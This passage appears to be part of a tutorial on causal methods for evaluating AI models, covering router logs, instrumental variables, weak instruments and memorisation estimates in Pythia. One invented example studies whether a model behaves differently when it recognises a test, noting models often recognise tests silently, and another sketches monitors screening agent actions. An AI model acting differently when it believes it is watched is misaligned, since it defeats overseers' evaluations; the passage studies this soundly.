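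Their method, PP-Rank, also uses an AI judge to predict votes on prompts that no person has rated, and corrects the predictions with weighted human votes, much like the doubly robust estimator. PP-Rank gives the judge less influence when the judge's predictions are poor. In synthetic experiments, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. Sargent and colleagues also prove that, unless the judge is perfect, the platform must keep choosing some comparisons at random. More precision would help, since the top model's plausible ranks ranged from 1 to 29 in an October 2026 snapshot of the mathematics leaderboard on Arena, a public voting site.

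*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) does not require Bradley-Terry scores to fit the preferences. One of its alternatives is a model's average probability of beating each of the others, which is 50% for all three models in the cycle. The method combines predicted preferences with the probability of observing a vote on each pair for a given prompt. It assumes that every pair has some chance of receiving a vote and that, for a given prompt, whether a vote is missing is unrelated to the preference.

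That last assumption is doubtful when users decide whether to give feedback. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) notes that ratings often cover less than a few percent of interactions and that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave them. Random routing does not solve this problem. Suppose the routing company flips a coin for each request, but users rate 4% of failed requests and only 1% of completed ones. Among rated requests, the completion rates would be about 54% for the large model and 37% for the small one, a gap of 17 points instead of 12.5. The paper's correction estimates quality separately for each topic and then weights the topics by their share of all traffic. It works if dissatisfied users rate more often only because they ask about different topics, which the paper calls a strong assumption. The correction would not help in this example, because failure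 itself prompts people to rate.

### What a developer has to log

Most of these methods fail if the company saves only the model's name and the outcome. A developer who wants to use deployment logs in this way should record, at the time of each decision:

- the inputs that the router or selection algorithm used, and the version of that algorithm
- every available option, the one it chose, and the probability of that choice
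- for questions about the content of answers, at least one answer the user did not see, with its relative probability or enough detail to rerun the system (prompt, model version and temperature)
- the outcome, along with whether the user had a chance to rate it and did so

The probability has to come from the router that made the decision. If the company updates its router weekly, recomputing old probabilities with the current version will produce the wrong weights. *RouteJudge* (2026) is a platform where people vote between answers from models that competing routers recommend. It records every router's choice as well as the vote, but to reweight the votes, an analyst would also need the probability that the platform would pick those two answers.

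Storage is cheap, but getting the unseen answer requires a second model call. Athey and colleagues point out that a developer can make these calls later, in batches, for a sample of interactions. Some model providers help by returning the probabilities of an answer's tokens, but others don't return them.

Agents that take many steps are harder to evaluate from logs. If a coin flip decides which of two models handles each of ten steps, any particular sequence of models has a probability of 1/1,024, so a run that followed it gets a weight of 1,024. Switching models early also changes the situation at every later step, so the saved outcome of the original run can't show what would have happened after a switch. For these reasons, *The Replay Gap* (2026) argues that methods for evaluating routers on single answers do not transfer to agents. Randomising once, at the start of each task, keeps the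 weights small, but the logs can then only be used to estimate the effect of using one model throughout.

The log should also record both the model the router chose and the model that answered. If the large model is overloaded and the system passes some of its requests to the small one, the router's choice is still random, but which model answers may depend on the time of day or the length of the request.

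## Instrumental variables when assignment was not random

Suppose the company never recorded its router's probabilities, and the router's choices depended on features of the requests that nobody saved. The evaluator then can't reweight the logs or compare requests that match on those features. But if something outside the router sometimes changed which model answered, that variation may serve as an instrument.

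### An outage of the large model

In the invented example, suppose the large model fails at random moments, and the small model handles every request until it returns.

| Invented | Normal periods | Outages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the large model handles | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| Completed within instructions | 79.25% | 70% | 9.25 points |

If outages affect completion only by moving requests to the small model, the whole loss of 9.25 points comes from the half of the requests that moved. The average loss per moved request is therefore 9.25/0.5 = 18.5 points. We can calculate this figure, called the Wald ratio, without knowing the difficulty of the requests or the router's probabilities.

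The ratio matches the average effect on the treated, not the 12.5-point average over all requests. This is because an outage affects only the requests that the router would normally send to the large model.

### The assumptions behind the ratio

Write Z = 1 for a normal period and Z = 0 for an outage. Let A(1) and A(0) show which model would answer a given request in each, with 1 for the large model and 0 for the small one. The argument needs four assumptions:

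- Relevance: Z changes the average of A.
- Independence: Z is unrelated to the potential outcomes and to A(1) and A(0). Requests that arrive during outages are like those that arrive at other times.
- Exclusion: Z affects the outcome only through A. A request that the small model handles turns out the same whether or not the large model is down.
- Monotonicity: Z never moves A in the opposite direction. No request goes to the large model because of an outage.

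Exclusion lets us write the outcome of every request as Y(0) + A·(Y(1) − Y(0)), with no separate term for the outage. Under independence, the two periods then differ on average by

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[(A(1) − A(0)) · (Y(1) − Y(0))].

Monotonicity means that A(1) − A(0) is either 1 or 0. Units with a value of 1 are compliers, because their condition follows the instrument. The right-hand side is therefore the share of compliers multiplied by their average effect. The share of compliers is also the difference in the average of A between the two periods, so dividing by that difference gives

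(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0]) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier].

Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist published this result in 1994 and named the quantity on the right the local average treatment effect.

A different instrument can have different compliers and so give a different estimate. If the small model failed at random and the large model took all the traffic, completion would rise from 79.25% to 82.5%, and the ratio would be 3.25/0.5 = 6.5 points. Each kind of outage moves a different half of the requests, so the average of 18.5 and 6.5 gives the overall effect of 12.5 points. Few evaluators will have two instruments that together move every request.

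An evaluator usually can't list the compliers, because when the small model answers during an outage, nobody knows which model the router would otherwise have picked. The evaluator can still describe them as a group. The outage lowers the large model's share of hard requests by 90 points and its share of easy ones by 10, so 90% of compliers are hard requests. If the company logged difficulty, it could also compute a ratio within each group. For easy requests this is (90.5 − 90)/0.1 = 5 points, and for hard ones (68 − 50)/0.9 = 20. Weighting the two equally gives 12.5 again, but this relies on the effect being the same for compliers and other requests of the same difficulty, which is true in this example by construction.

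### Two-stage least squares

The Wald ratio handles one yes-or-no instrument and no other variables. Two-stage least squares extends it to several instruments, continuous causes and recorded covariates. The first stage regresses the cause on the instrument and the covariates, and keeps the predicted values. The second regresses the outcome on those predictions and the same covariates. With the outage as the only instrument, the predicted share at the large model is 0.5 in normal periods and 0 in outages, and the second-stage slope is again 9.25/0.5 = 18.5 points. (Analysts normally let software run both stages together, because the standard errors from a second regression run by hand are wrong.)

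The method also corrects the misleading slope in the earlier system with X = A + U and Y = X + U + e. In that system, A was a random influence on X, not the choice of model. The analyst can use A as an instrument because it was recorded, changes X, is unrelated to the confounder U and affects Y only through X. The instrumental-variable slope is Cov(Y, A)/Cov(X, A) = 1/1 = 1, the causal value, whereas ordinary regression gave 1.5. With a million rows, the 95% interval would run from about 0.997 to 1.003.

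Two-stage least squares assumes straight-line relationships and the same effect for everyone, although under weaker conditions its estimate can still be interpreted as a local average effect. Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Deep IV*, replaced the two regressions with neural networks. Their running example is an airline whose prices and sales both rise during a conference that the airline doesn't know about. A model fitted to past sales might predict that raising prices would increase sales. The cost of fuel can serve as an instrument because it changes ticket prices and, they assume, has nothing to do with demand for tickets.

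Their first network predicts the whole distribution of the price p from fuel costs z and recorded features x such as holidays. The second network learns a function h(p, x) for expected sales at a price that somebody sets. It minimises

Σ (y − ∫ h(p, x) dF(p | x, z))²,

which is the squared gap between actual sales and the average of h over the predicted prices. The network needs the full distribution because the average of a curved function differs from the function's value at the average price.

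Hartford and colleagues point out that this approach makes held-out data useful for choosing a model. In the invented system, the first stage replaces X with its prediction, A. Predicting Y as b·A leaves an error of (1 − b)A + 2U + e, with variance 5.0 for the causal slope of 1 and 5.25 for a slope of 1.5. Both errors are much larger than in the ordinary test, but the causal slope now has the lower one. This ranking is reliable only if the instrument is valid. If A also affected Y directly, for example, the same test would favour a wrong slope. A later section covers methods that use instruments to train predictors for shifted conditions.

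### Outages that are not random

Outages tend to happen under heavy load, when the requests may also be different. Suppose that 60% of requests during outages are hard, instead of the usual 50%. The small model then completes 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66%, and the ratio becomes (79.25 − 66)/0.5 = 26.5 points. The harder requests lower completion by 4 points, and dividing by 0.5 doubles this to an error of 8 points. If the company logged difficulty, computing the ratio separately for easy and hard requests would remove the error. The error would remain if the requests differed in some way that nobody logged.

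The exclusion restriction can also fail. The small model gets twice its normal traffic during an outage. If the extra load caused timeouts that lowered completion by 2 points, to 68%, the ratio would be 22.5.

Researchers have used real ChatGPT outages as an instrument, though to study people rather than the model. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, followed 113 students in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. The researchers couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they compared each student's code with 50 ChatGPT solutions to the same question and used its similarity to the closest match as a measure of use. Their instrument was the number of seconds a reported outage overlapped with the student's work on the question.

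Grades ran from 0 to 1. In an ordinary regression with controls, the estimated effect of code identical to ChatGPT's was +0.18 on the current question and −0.02 on later questions. With the instruments, the estimated effect was −0.35 (standard error 0.56) on the current question, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.06 (standard error 0.02) on later questions. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the +0.18 came partly from measurement error, because a student who writes a correct solution alone will produce code that resembles ChatGPT's.

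Students who work slowly experience more outages, so the researchers controlled for the time each student took. But an outage can also slow a student down, and controlling for something the instrument affects can introduce a new bias. The same concern applies to their control for similarity to classmates' code, since students may copy from each other more when ChatGPT is unavailable. The negative effect on later grades is plausible, but its estimated size depends on these controls.

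Outage studies also have less data than they appear to. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses ChatGPT outages to study stock trading, and a summary on Marginal Revolution reports that trading volume fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. A related project on retail investors, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026), counts 21 full outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. Millions of trades may take place during those outages, but they provide only 21 separate changes in the instrument.

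The routing company would have the same difficulty. Suppose the share of hard requests has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across outages, so that the small model's completion rate varies by 4 points. With four outages, this variation alone gives the ratio a standard error of 4 points, however many requests arrive during each outage. With 21 outages, the standard error would be about 1.7 points.

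### A test cue as an instrument

In a second invented case, an evaluator wants to know whether recognising a test makes a model refuse more. The evaluator can't directly assign which prompts the model recognises as tests, so they add a cue, a sentence announcing a test, to a random half of the prompts.

| Invented | No cue | Cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises a test | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
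| The model refuses | 70% | 82% | 12 points |

The ratio is 12/40 = 0.30. If the assumptions hold, recognising a test raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points among prompts where the cue determines whether the model recognises the test.

Randomising the cue secures independence but not exclusion, because the cue's wording can make a model more cautious whether or not it recognises a test. In the experiment by Garg and colleagues, for instance, the note about an AI safety team also reminded the model of usage policies. If the invented cue directly adds 4 points to refusals, recognition accounts for only 8 of the 12 points, and its effect is 8/40 = 0.20. In general, the error in the estimate is the direct effect divided by the change in the cause, here 4/0.4 = 10 points. A direct effect of 12 points would explain the entire result even if recognition had no effect.

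#### Checking exclusion and monotonicity

Researchers can partly check exclusion by looking at units on which the instrument should have no effect. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment that gave some of Alibaba's customer service staff access to an AI assistant. Access was the instrument for the share of chats in which staff used the assistant. Exclusion would fail if access changed their work in some other way, for example by making them feel watched. The researchers examined staff who had access but never used the assistant, and found no statistically significant effects of access on key outcomes. This supports exclusion, although people who ignore a new tool may also be the least likely to respond to having access to it.

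This check is easier with a language model, because the evaluator can run each prompt with and without the cue. If refusals rise among prompts where recognition stayed the same, the cue must be affecting refusals in some way other than through recognition. In the invented case, a direct effect of 4 points on every prompt would raise refusals among those prompts by 4 points.

Monotonicity, the assumption that the cue never removes recognition, may also fail. Announcing a test could make a model less likely to believe it is being tested, if it concludes that a real user is trying to get round its rules. Suppose the cue creates recognition on 50% of prompts and removes it on 10%, and that recognition raises refusals by 20 points in the first group and lowers them by 20 in the second. Recognition rises by 40 points overall. The first group adds 0.5 × 20 = 10 points to the overall refusal rate,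 and the second adds 0.1 × 20 = 2, because the cue removes recognition that was lowering refusals. The ratio is again 12/40 = 0.30, although no prompt has an effect of 30 points. Paired runs with and without the cue would reveal the prompts on which it removes recognition, provided the evaluator can measure recognition and the model answers without random sampling.

#### Measuring recognition

Recognition is hard to measure, and a poor measure distorts the ratio. If the model mentions in writing only half of the tests it recognises, the measured share goes from 10% to 30% and the ratio doubles to 0.60. This is a serious concern because models often seem to recognise tests without saying so.

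The cue must also change recognition enough to give a usable estimate. In Donnelly and colleagues' simulated office scenarios, an announcement raised their signal of awareness by only 0.2 points. A one-point change in any behaviour would therefore imply an effect of 500 points, which is impossible because a rate can change by at most 100. When the cause and outcome are both yes-or-no, a ratio above 1 must result from sampling noise, mismeasurement or a false assumption.

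The same approach works for other features of a model's answers. Athey and colleagues note that a system prompt promoting friendliness makes replies friendlier on average, though not in every case, so random assignment of the prompt could be an instrument for friendliness. The exclusion problem returns if the prompt also makes replies longer or more flattering.

### Instruments from experiments and changing rules

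Analysts can often reuse experiments that companies ran for another purpose. According to Athey and colleagues, Hartford and colleagues combined several experiments that compared ranking algorithms to estimate the effect of where an item appears on the display. The experiments did not randomise position, but they sent users to different algorithms, which put the same item in different places. Hartford and colleagues therefore used the indicator for the experiment as the instrument for position.

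A developer with an archive of old tests of routers or system prompts could do something similar. The method's weakness is that a new ranking algorithm changes an item's neighbours as well as its position. An advertisement that drops to second place may lose clicks partly because the one now above it is more attractive. Using many experiments helps only if their side effects differ and roughly cancel.

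#### Applicants who respond to the rule

A changing decision rule can also be an instrument. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) consider a university that uses a formula to predict applicants' college grades from their school records and test scores. Applicants know the formula's weights and put effort into whatever it rewards. Family background, which is not recorded, affects both their test scores and their college grades, so ordinary regression gives a biased estimate of the effect of test scores on college grades.

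Suppose the university uses a single test and gives it weight θ. An applicant's score is x = b + kθ, where b is the score without extra effort and k is how strongly the applicant responds to the weight. College grades are y = βx + o, where β is the effect of the score on grades and o is everything else that affects them. The applicant's background influences b, k and o. If the university varies θ at random over time, θ is unrelated to all three, and Cov(y, θ)/Cov(x, θ) = β.

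Harris (2021), in a summary also titled *Strategic instrumental variable regression*, describes a test on partly artificial data. The researchers used the records of 1,000 students to generate applicants from advantaged or disadvantaged backgrounds. They set the true effect on college grades to zero for scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, and to 0.5 for high-school grades. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 more SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05 grade points. Two-stage least squares estimates approached the true values, with an error that shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of applicants.

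The researchers built the exclusion restriction into those data, so the test can't show that it holds for real applicants. The restriction would fail if people responded to a rule by changing things that aren't in the record. Harris and colleagues discuss a rival model, by Yonadav Shavit and others, in which people can do this. They give the example of a driver who wants a lower car insurance premium and starts to drive more safely in ways that the insurer doesn't measure. The pricing rule then affects accidents through these unrecorded changes. The rival model seems closer to the position of an AI developer who knows how a benchmark weights its tasks, since the developer can respond by changing training data and much else that benchmark scores don't record. Harris and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes linear relations and applicants who fully understand the rule.

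### Instruments for a language model's own behaviour

In *Aligning as Debiasing* (2024), Yu Xia and colleagues treat a reward model as an instrument. They argue that pretraining data and prompts confound the relation between a language model and its output, and that the reward model intervenes on the language model through reinforcement learning. Exclusion is partly credible because the reward model is not used to generate answers after training. But exclusion fails if the evaluator scores the answers with the same reward model, because the instrument would then affect the measured outcome directly.

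Independence is harder to defend. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it may inherit the patterns in pretraining data that Xia and colleagues name as a confounder. The preference data can add other confounders. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of jargon. An instrument must also vary. A developer could randomly assign different reward models to copies of a language model and compute a ratio from the results. Xia and colleagues instead use the difference in reward between the original and the modified model as a training signal, so the idea of an instrumental variable explains where their method came from, but the method doesn't estimate a causal effect.

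A short search for instrumental-variable studies of language-model behaviour from 2025 and 2026 turned up one, *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues studied search systems built on pretrained language models such as BERT, which tend to rank machine-written documents above human ones with the same content. They suspected that the cause was perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, which is usually lower for machine-written text. They had Llama 2 rewrite human documents and used the source of each document, human or machine, as an instrument for its perplexity.

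Six search models and three datasets gave 18 estimates. Ten were significant at the 5% level, and all ten indicated that lower perplexity raises the relevance score. On SCIDOCS, a dataset of scientific papers, only one of the six estimates was significant.

With a single yes-or-no instrument, each estimate is the difference in relevance scores between the two versions of the documents, divided by the difference in their perplexity. The numerator is the preference for machine-written text that the study was meant to explain. A significant estimate therefore confirms the preference, but attributing it to perplexity depends entirely on the exclusion assumption, which is that rewriting affects scores only through perplexity. Rewriting can also change a text's length, sentence structure and clarity, and any of these could affect its score.

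Their other experiment avoids part of this problem by comparing only machine-written versions. They varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the writing is, and found correlations below −0.8 between average perplexity and average relevance score on all three datasets. But temperature changes a document's wording as well as its predictability, so this is suggestive, not conclusive, evidence that perplexity itself affects relevance scores.

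### Judges and missing outcomes

Some decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, the records can't show whether the defendant would have appeared in court if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, calls this the selective labels problem. The study used arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013 to test whether an algorithm could choose better than judges whom to release.

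Predicting from released defendants alone is risky, because a judge may jail one defendant and release another with an identical file for a reason the file doesn't record, such as behaviour in court. The jailed defendant might have been much more likely to miss the trial.

Within the same courthouse and shift, courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release many more people than others. The defendants whom lenient judges release therefore include people a stricter judge would have jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues started with everyone the lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose the riskiest to jail until the release rate matched that of the stricter judges. They could then use observed outcomes to compare the failure rates of the defendants who remained released and those the stricter judges had released.

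Human review of AI agents has the same structure. Suppose a company randomly assigns an agent's proposed actions to lenient or strict reviewers, 1,000 to each group. The lenient reviewers approve 900, of which 90 cause harm. The strict reviewers approve 600, of which 30 cause harm. An automated monitor then ranks the lenient reviewers' 900 approved actions by risk and would have blocked the riskiest 300. If 12 of the remaining 600 caused harm, the lenient reviewers and the monitor together would have done better than the strict reviewers at the same approval rate. The company can make this comparison because it observed the outcomes of all 900 actions, but it can't judge a monitor that would approve any of the 100 actions the lenient reviewers blocked.

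The bail study's headline results come from a simulation in which the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without raising crime. These estimates require additional assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which the comparison with lenient judges can only partly check.

Other researchers use a judge's leniency as an ordinary instrument for detention. Monotonicity then requires that a strict judge would jail anyone a lenient judge would jail. A judge who is strict about drugs but lenient about violence can violate this assumption. Exclusion fails if strict judges also differ in other decisions that affect the defendant. Comparing release rates doesn't reveal either problem. The same concerns would apply to reviewers who specialise in certain kinds of risk.

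### Weak instruments

An instrument that barely changes the cause gives a ratio with a denominator close to zero. Suppose the large model sometimes runs short of capacity, and its share of requests drops from 50% to 45% rather than to zero. With 2,000 requests from each kind of period, the ratio has a standard error of about 27 points, compared with about 2.8 for a complete outage. The bias from small violations of exclusion also grows. The 2-point loss from an overloaded small model added 4 points to the ratio during a complete outage, but would add 40 here.

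The usual diagnostic is the first-stage F statistic, which tests whether the instruments predict the cause after allowing for the covariates. Douglas Staiger and James Stock suggested in 1997 that a value below 10 is a warning sign. The F statistic for the capacity shortage is about 10, just above that threshold, yet the usual 95% interval runs from −35 to +72 points.

An older method, from Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin in 1949, remains valid however weak the instrument is. For each candidate effect β, the analyst computes Y − βA for every request and tests whether its average differs between the two periods. The confidence interval contains every β that the test doesn't reject. For the capacity shortage, it runs from −33 to +108 points, a range so wide that it includes impossible values, so we can learn almost nothing about the effect from these data.

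With many weak instruments, two-stage least squares can give a precise but wrong estimate. In 1991 Angrist and Alan Krueger used quarter of birth as an instrument for years of schooling, because school-leaving laws let some children leave earlier than others. Some of their regressions used well over a hundred instruments, formed by combining quarter of birth with year and state. John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker later replaced the real quarters of birth with random numbers. The resulting estimates were close to those from ordinary regression and had reasonable-looking standard errors, even though the random instruments contained no information about schooling.

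This happened with more than 300,000 records. A first stage with so many useless instruments fits chance patterns in schooling, including the part of schooling that reflects the confounders. The predicted values then carry the confounding into the second stage. An evaluator with hundreds of old experiments could make the same mistake if most of those experiments hardly changed the cause.

When there are several causes, a separate F statistic for each may not be enough to show that the instruments are strong, because the instruments must also move the causes in different ways. Lehmann and colleagues study two causes, current and past use of ChatGPT. They report first-stage F statistics of 13.91 and 5.60 but don't say whether these test the outage variables alone, so readers can't easily tell how strong the instruments are.

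### Criticism of published practice

Several large reviews suggest that researchers have been too confident in their instrumental-variable estimates. Alwyn Young (2022) re-examined 1,309 instrumental-variable regressions from 30 economics papers. He found that the published results exaggerated the statistical significance of the instruments, and that the estimates were rarely precise enough to reject the ordinary regression estimates they were meant to correct. David Lee and colleagues (2022) showed that, with one instrument, the conventional 5% test is guaranteed to be reliable only if the first-stage F-statistic exceeds 104.7. In political science, Apoorva Lal and colleagues (2024) replicated 67 articles and found that researchers often overstated the strength of their instruments by ignoring clustering. An evaluator would make the same mistake by treating requests affected by the same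 outage as independent.

Lal and colleagues also found that the instrumental-variable estimate was usually larger than the ordinary least-squares estimate, and that in observational studies the gap grew as the instrument got weaker. Studies with randomised instruments didn't show this pattern. Small violations of exclusion or independence would produce it, because a weak first stage magnifies the bias they cause.

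Angrist and Michal Kolesár (2024) replied to the statistical part of the criticism. They argue that the worst case requires far stronger confounding than most applied studies probably have, and that conventional intervals with a single instrument are usually reliable. They also warn that discarding studies with a low F can make bias worse, because it selects samples in which the first stage looks strong by chance. Their reply is convincing for one instrument and moderate confounding. An evaluator of AI models has less reason to assume moderate confounding, because the estimate from the router's logs had the wrong sign. But the evaluator can often design an instrument strong enough that the degree of confounding matters little.

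The reply doesn't address exclusion, which an F statistic can't measure. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) notes that relevance can be tested, while exclusion and independence need support from theory, expertise or natural experiments. *Mining Causality* (2024) calls narratives the main way researchers support exclusion. Both papers propose using language models to search for new instruments. This could help researchers find candidates, but a language model can also write a persuasive narrative for a bad instrument.

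Many studies of whether poverty causes conflict have used rainfall as an instrument for income in farming regions. They assumed exclusion, meaning that rainfall affects conflict only through income. Heather Sarsons (2015) looked at Indian districts downstream of dams, where income depended much less on rain. Rainfall still predicted riots there, so it probably affected them by some route other than income. Jonathan Mellon later catalogued nearly 200 variables that earlier studies had linked to weather, each of which could violate exclusion in a study that uses weather as an instrument.

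Economists have also disagreed about whether a local effect is useful. Angus Deaton objected in 2010 that the instrument determines which effect is estimated, and that the compliers may not be a population anyone wants to study. Imbens answered, in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, that a credible estimate for some units is more useful than an unreliable one for all of them, as long as researchers specify which units it covers. The routing example partly supports both views. The 18.5-point estimate is correct and useful for an outage plan, but a company that used it to decide whether to retire the small model would overstate the gain almost threefold.

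## Natural experiments in training: difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity

Outages and test cues change the conditions around a finished model, but some questions are about how developers made it. An evaluator may want to know whether a model can recite a passage because it trained on that passage, or whether a larger vocabulary would have made it more likely to write a certain word. The obvious experiment is to train the model again with that one thing changed. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, treat this as the ideal but add that training even one large language model is difficult. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that measuring memorisation this way means retraining the model separately without each string of interest. Training runs also differ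 by chance, so researchers average over several, and the average describes a type of model rather than the one a company has deployed.

A single training run contains some usable variation. Developers normally shuffle their data, so it is random whether a model is trained on a text early, late or, if the text is in the validation set, never. Training pipelines also have fixed cutoffs, such as the size of the vocabulary and the last date of data collection, and cases just on either side of a cutoff are often similar.

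### Difference-in-differences

Suppose an evaluator has two checkpoints (saved copies) of a model, one from just before it trained on a batch of text and one from just after. The evaluator measures the log-likelihood that each checkpoint gives the batch and some held-out text. Log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives a text, measured in nats, and higher is better.

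| Average log-likelihood (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch the model trained on | −5,000 | −4,940 | +60 |
| Held-out text | −4,980 | −4,930 | +50 |

The batch was harder than the held-out text to begin with, so its score of 10 nats below the held-out text at the later checkpoint doesn't show that training on it did harm. The batch's own gain of 60 nats overstates the effect of training on it, because the model was improving on all text at the time. Difference-in-differences subtracts the held-out text's gain from the batch's gain, which gives an estimated effect of 60 − 50 = 10 nats.

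In general, write g for the step at which the model trains on a batch, c for a later checkpoint, and ∞ for text that the model never trains on. With Ȳ for the average score, the estimate is

[Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)].

The estimand is the average effect on the treated, E[Y_c(g) − Y_c(∞) | G = g], where G is the step at which the model actually trained on the text. Nobody observes how well the model would have predicted the batch without training on it, so we estimate this using two assumptions. The no-anticipation assumption is that training on the batch has no effect before it happens, so −5,000 is the batch's untrained score at the earlier checkpoint. The parallel-trends assumption is that, without training on the batch, its score would have risen by 50 nats, as the held-out text's did, to −4,950. It actually rose to −4,940, so the effect is 10 nats.

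### Memorisation profiles in Pythia

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied this design to language-model training. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data, its order and regular checkpoints. They analysed six sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

1. Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,049 tokens. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers treated all the text between two checkpoints, about a million sequences, as one "macro-batch".
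2. They sampled 100 sequences from each macro-batch. For the macro-batch that ends at step 40,000, for example, the "before" checkpoint is step 39,000.
3. The comparison group was 2,000 sequences from a validation set that, according to Pythia's developers, the models never trained on.
4. They scored every sequence at 96 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 95,000, which is roughly one pass through the data.
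5. They put the estimates in a grid with one row per macro-batch and one column per checkpoint. This grid is the memorisation profile.

Each profile contains 4,560 estimates of memorisation at or after training, so the researchers used confidence intervals that correct for multiple testing.

The effect measured straight after the model trained on a text was larger early in the run, and it rose and fell with the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's weights. Much of the effect then faded, and on average what remained levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model saw the text. By step 95,000, many macro-batches had no statistically significant effect left, and the most recent macro-batches had the largest effects. The 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorisation, while larger models retained more.

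Lesci and colleagues conclude that developers should put text they don't want a model to memorise in early batches. An earlier study by Pythia's developers found no effect of position, and Lesci and colleagues suspect the results differ because the studies used different metrics and statistical methods. Their advice may also depend on the learning-rate schedule. All the models followed the same kind of schedule, so the profile can't separate the effect of a text's position from the effect of the learning rate at that point in training.

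The profiles were also similar across model sizes, and the 410-million-parameter model's profile predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's well. Using small models to predict memorisation in large ones could save a lot of money. However, some of the agreement may come from the shared sample, because all the models saw the same data in the same order. If the 100 sequences sampled from one macro-batch happened to be easy to memorise, they would raise the estimates at every size.

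#### When the comparison group misleads

Parallel trends fails if the model would have improved at different rates on the two kinds of text anyway. Suppose the held-out text includes near-copies of documents the model trains on between the two checkpoints. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) cites evidence that language models memorise substantially across near-duplicates, which are widespread in training data. If the near-copies improved the model's score on the held-out text by an extra 10 nats, the estimate in the invented example would drop from 10 to zero. Lesci and colleagues chose models trained on deduplicated data, but removing duplicates within a training set doesn't necessarily remove its overlap with the validation set.

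The usual check compares the batch with the held-out text at checkpoints from before the model reached the batch. The gap between them, 20 nats in the example, should stay constant. If it was already closing, the later estimate is suspect. A steady gap doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel afterwards. An evaluator can also replace the held-out text with batches the model hasn't reached yet. Shuffling makes these batches comparable, but none remain at the end of training.

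The no-anticipation assumption fails once the training data repeat, because the model has already seen the documents in each "new" batch. The Pythia models made about one and a half passes through their data, so the main analysis stops at step 95,000.

When checkpoints are widely spaced, the "immediate" effect includes text the model saw up to 1,000 steps earlier, some of which it may already have begun to forget. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested another method that relies on sparse checkpoints and found that it tracked exact calculations better late in training, when the weights change less between checkpoints. Checkpoints are also noisy, and difference-in-differences removes only the fluctuations that affect both groups equally. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), differences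 on a grammar test changed sign in five or six of 12 comparisons, depending on which stretch of training the researchers averaged over.

The estimate is also an average over a macro-batch in one training run. A novelist can't use it to determine whether the model memorised a particular book, because memorisation of that book may be far from the average.

#### Later work on the same question

Wei and colleagues used Pythia to study how repeating some datasets during training affects memorisation. The models saw Wikipedia, for example, up to three times. Because the split between training and test text was random, they could estimate this effect much as in a randomised trial. The choice of which datasets to include was not randomised, so their analysis of that choice is correlational, and they describe it as weaker.

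Others have looked for experiments that need less computation. *TRAP* (2026) argues that one pair of models, trained on the same kind of data with and without an example, gives an unbiased estimate of the example's effect. But the two models also differ by chance, so the estimate may still be far off. *LeakScale* (2026) measures how much a model gains from having seen benchmark problems. It trained two adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on opposite halves of the problems. It then compared results on each problem with and without exposure, so the gap could not come from some problems being easier. Exposure raised accuracy in all four combinations of model and programming task. The gain persisted under two reformulations of the tasks, averaging 6.3 points under one and 4.1 under the other.

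Fine-tuning an adapter takes much less compute than training a model from scratch, so this kind of experiment is preferable to a natural one for questions about fine-tuning. Adapter experiments don't show how much a model retains from a text that appeared once in its pretraining data, which the Pythia design measures.

The subtraction is also useful when researchers train every model themselves. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) compares how much grammatical accuracy standard models and "looped" models, which reuse the same layers, lose when training includes images. Adding images also changed the text in the training set. Subtracting one loss from the other removes the effect of the new text if that effect is the same for both architectures. But if looped models do better with the new text, that difference remains in the estimate and looks like a response to images.

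### Regression discontinuity

Regression discontinuity generalises the case of the router with a cutoff difficulty score, whose logs reveal the large model's effect on borderline requests. The running variable is the number that determines treatment (the score), and the cutoff K is the value at which treatment switches. The continuity assumption is that, without the switch, the average outcome would change smoothly across the cutoff. Any jump there is then the effect of the treatment. If units below the cutoff get the treatment, the effect at the cutoff is

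lim_{k→K⁻} E[Y | k] − lim_{k→K⁺} E[Y | k],

which is the average outcome approaching K from below minus the average approaching it from above.

#### Subwords on either side of the vocabulary limit

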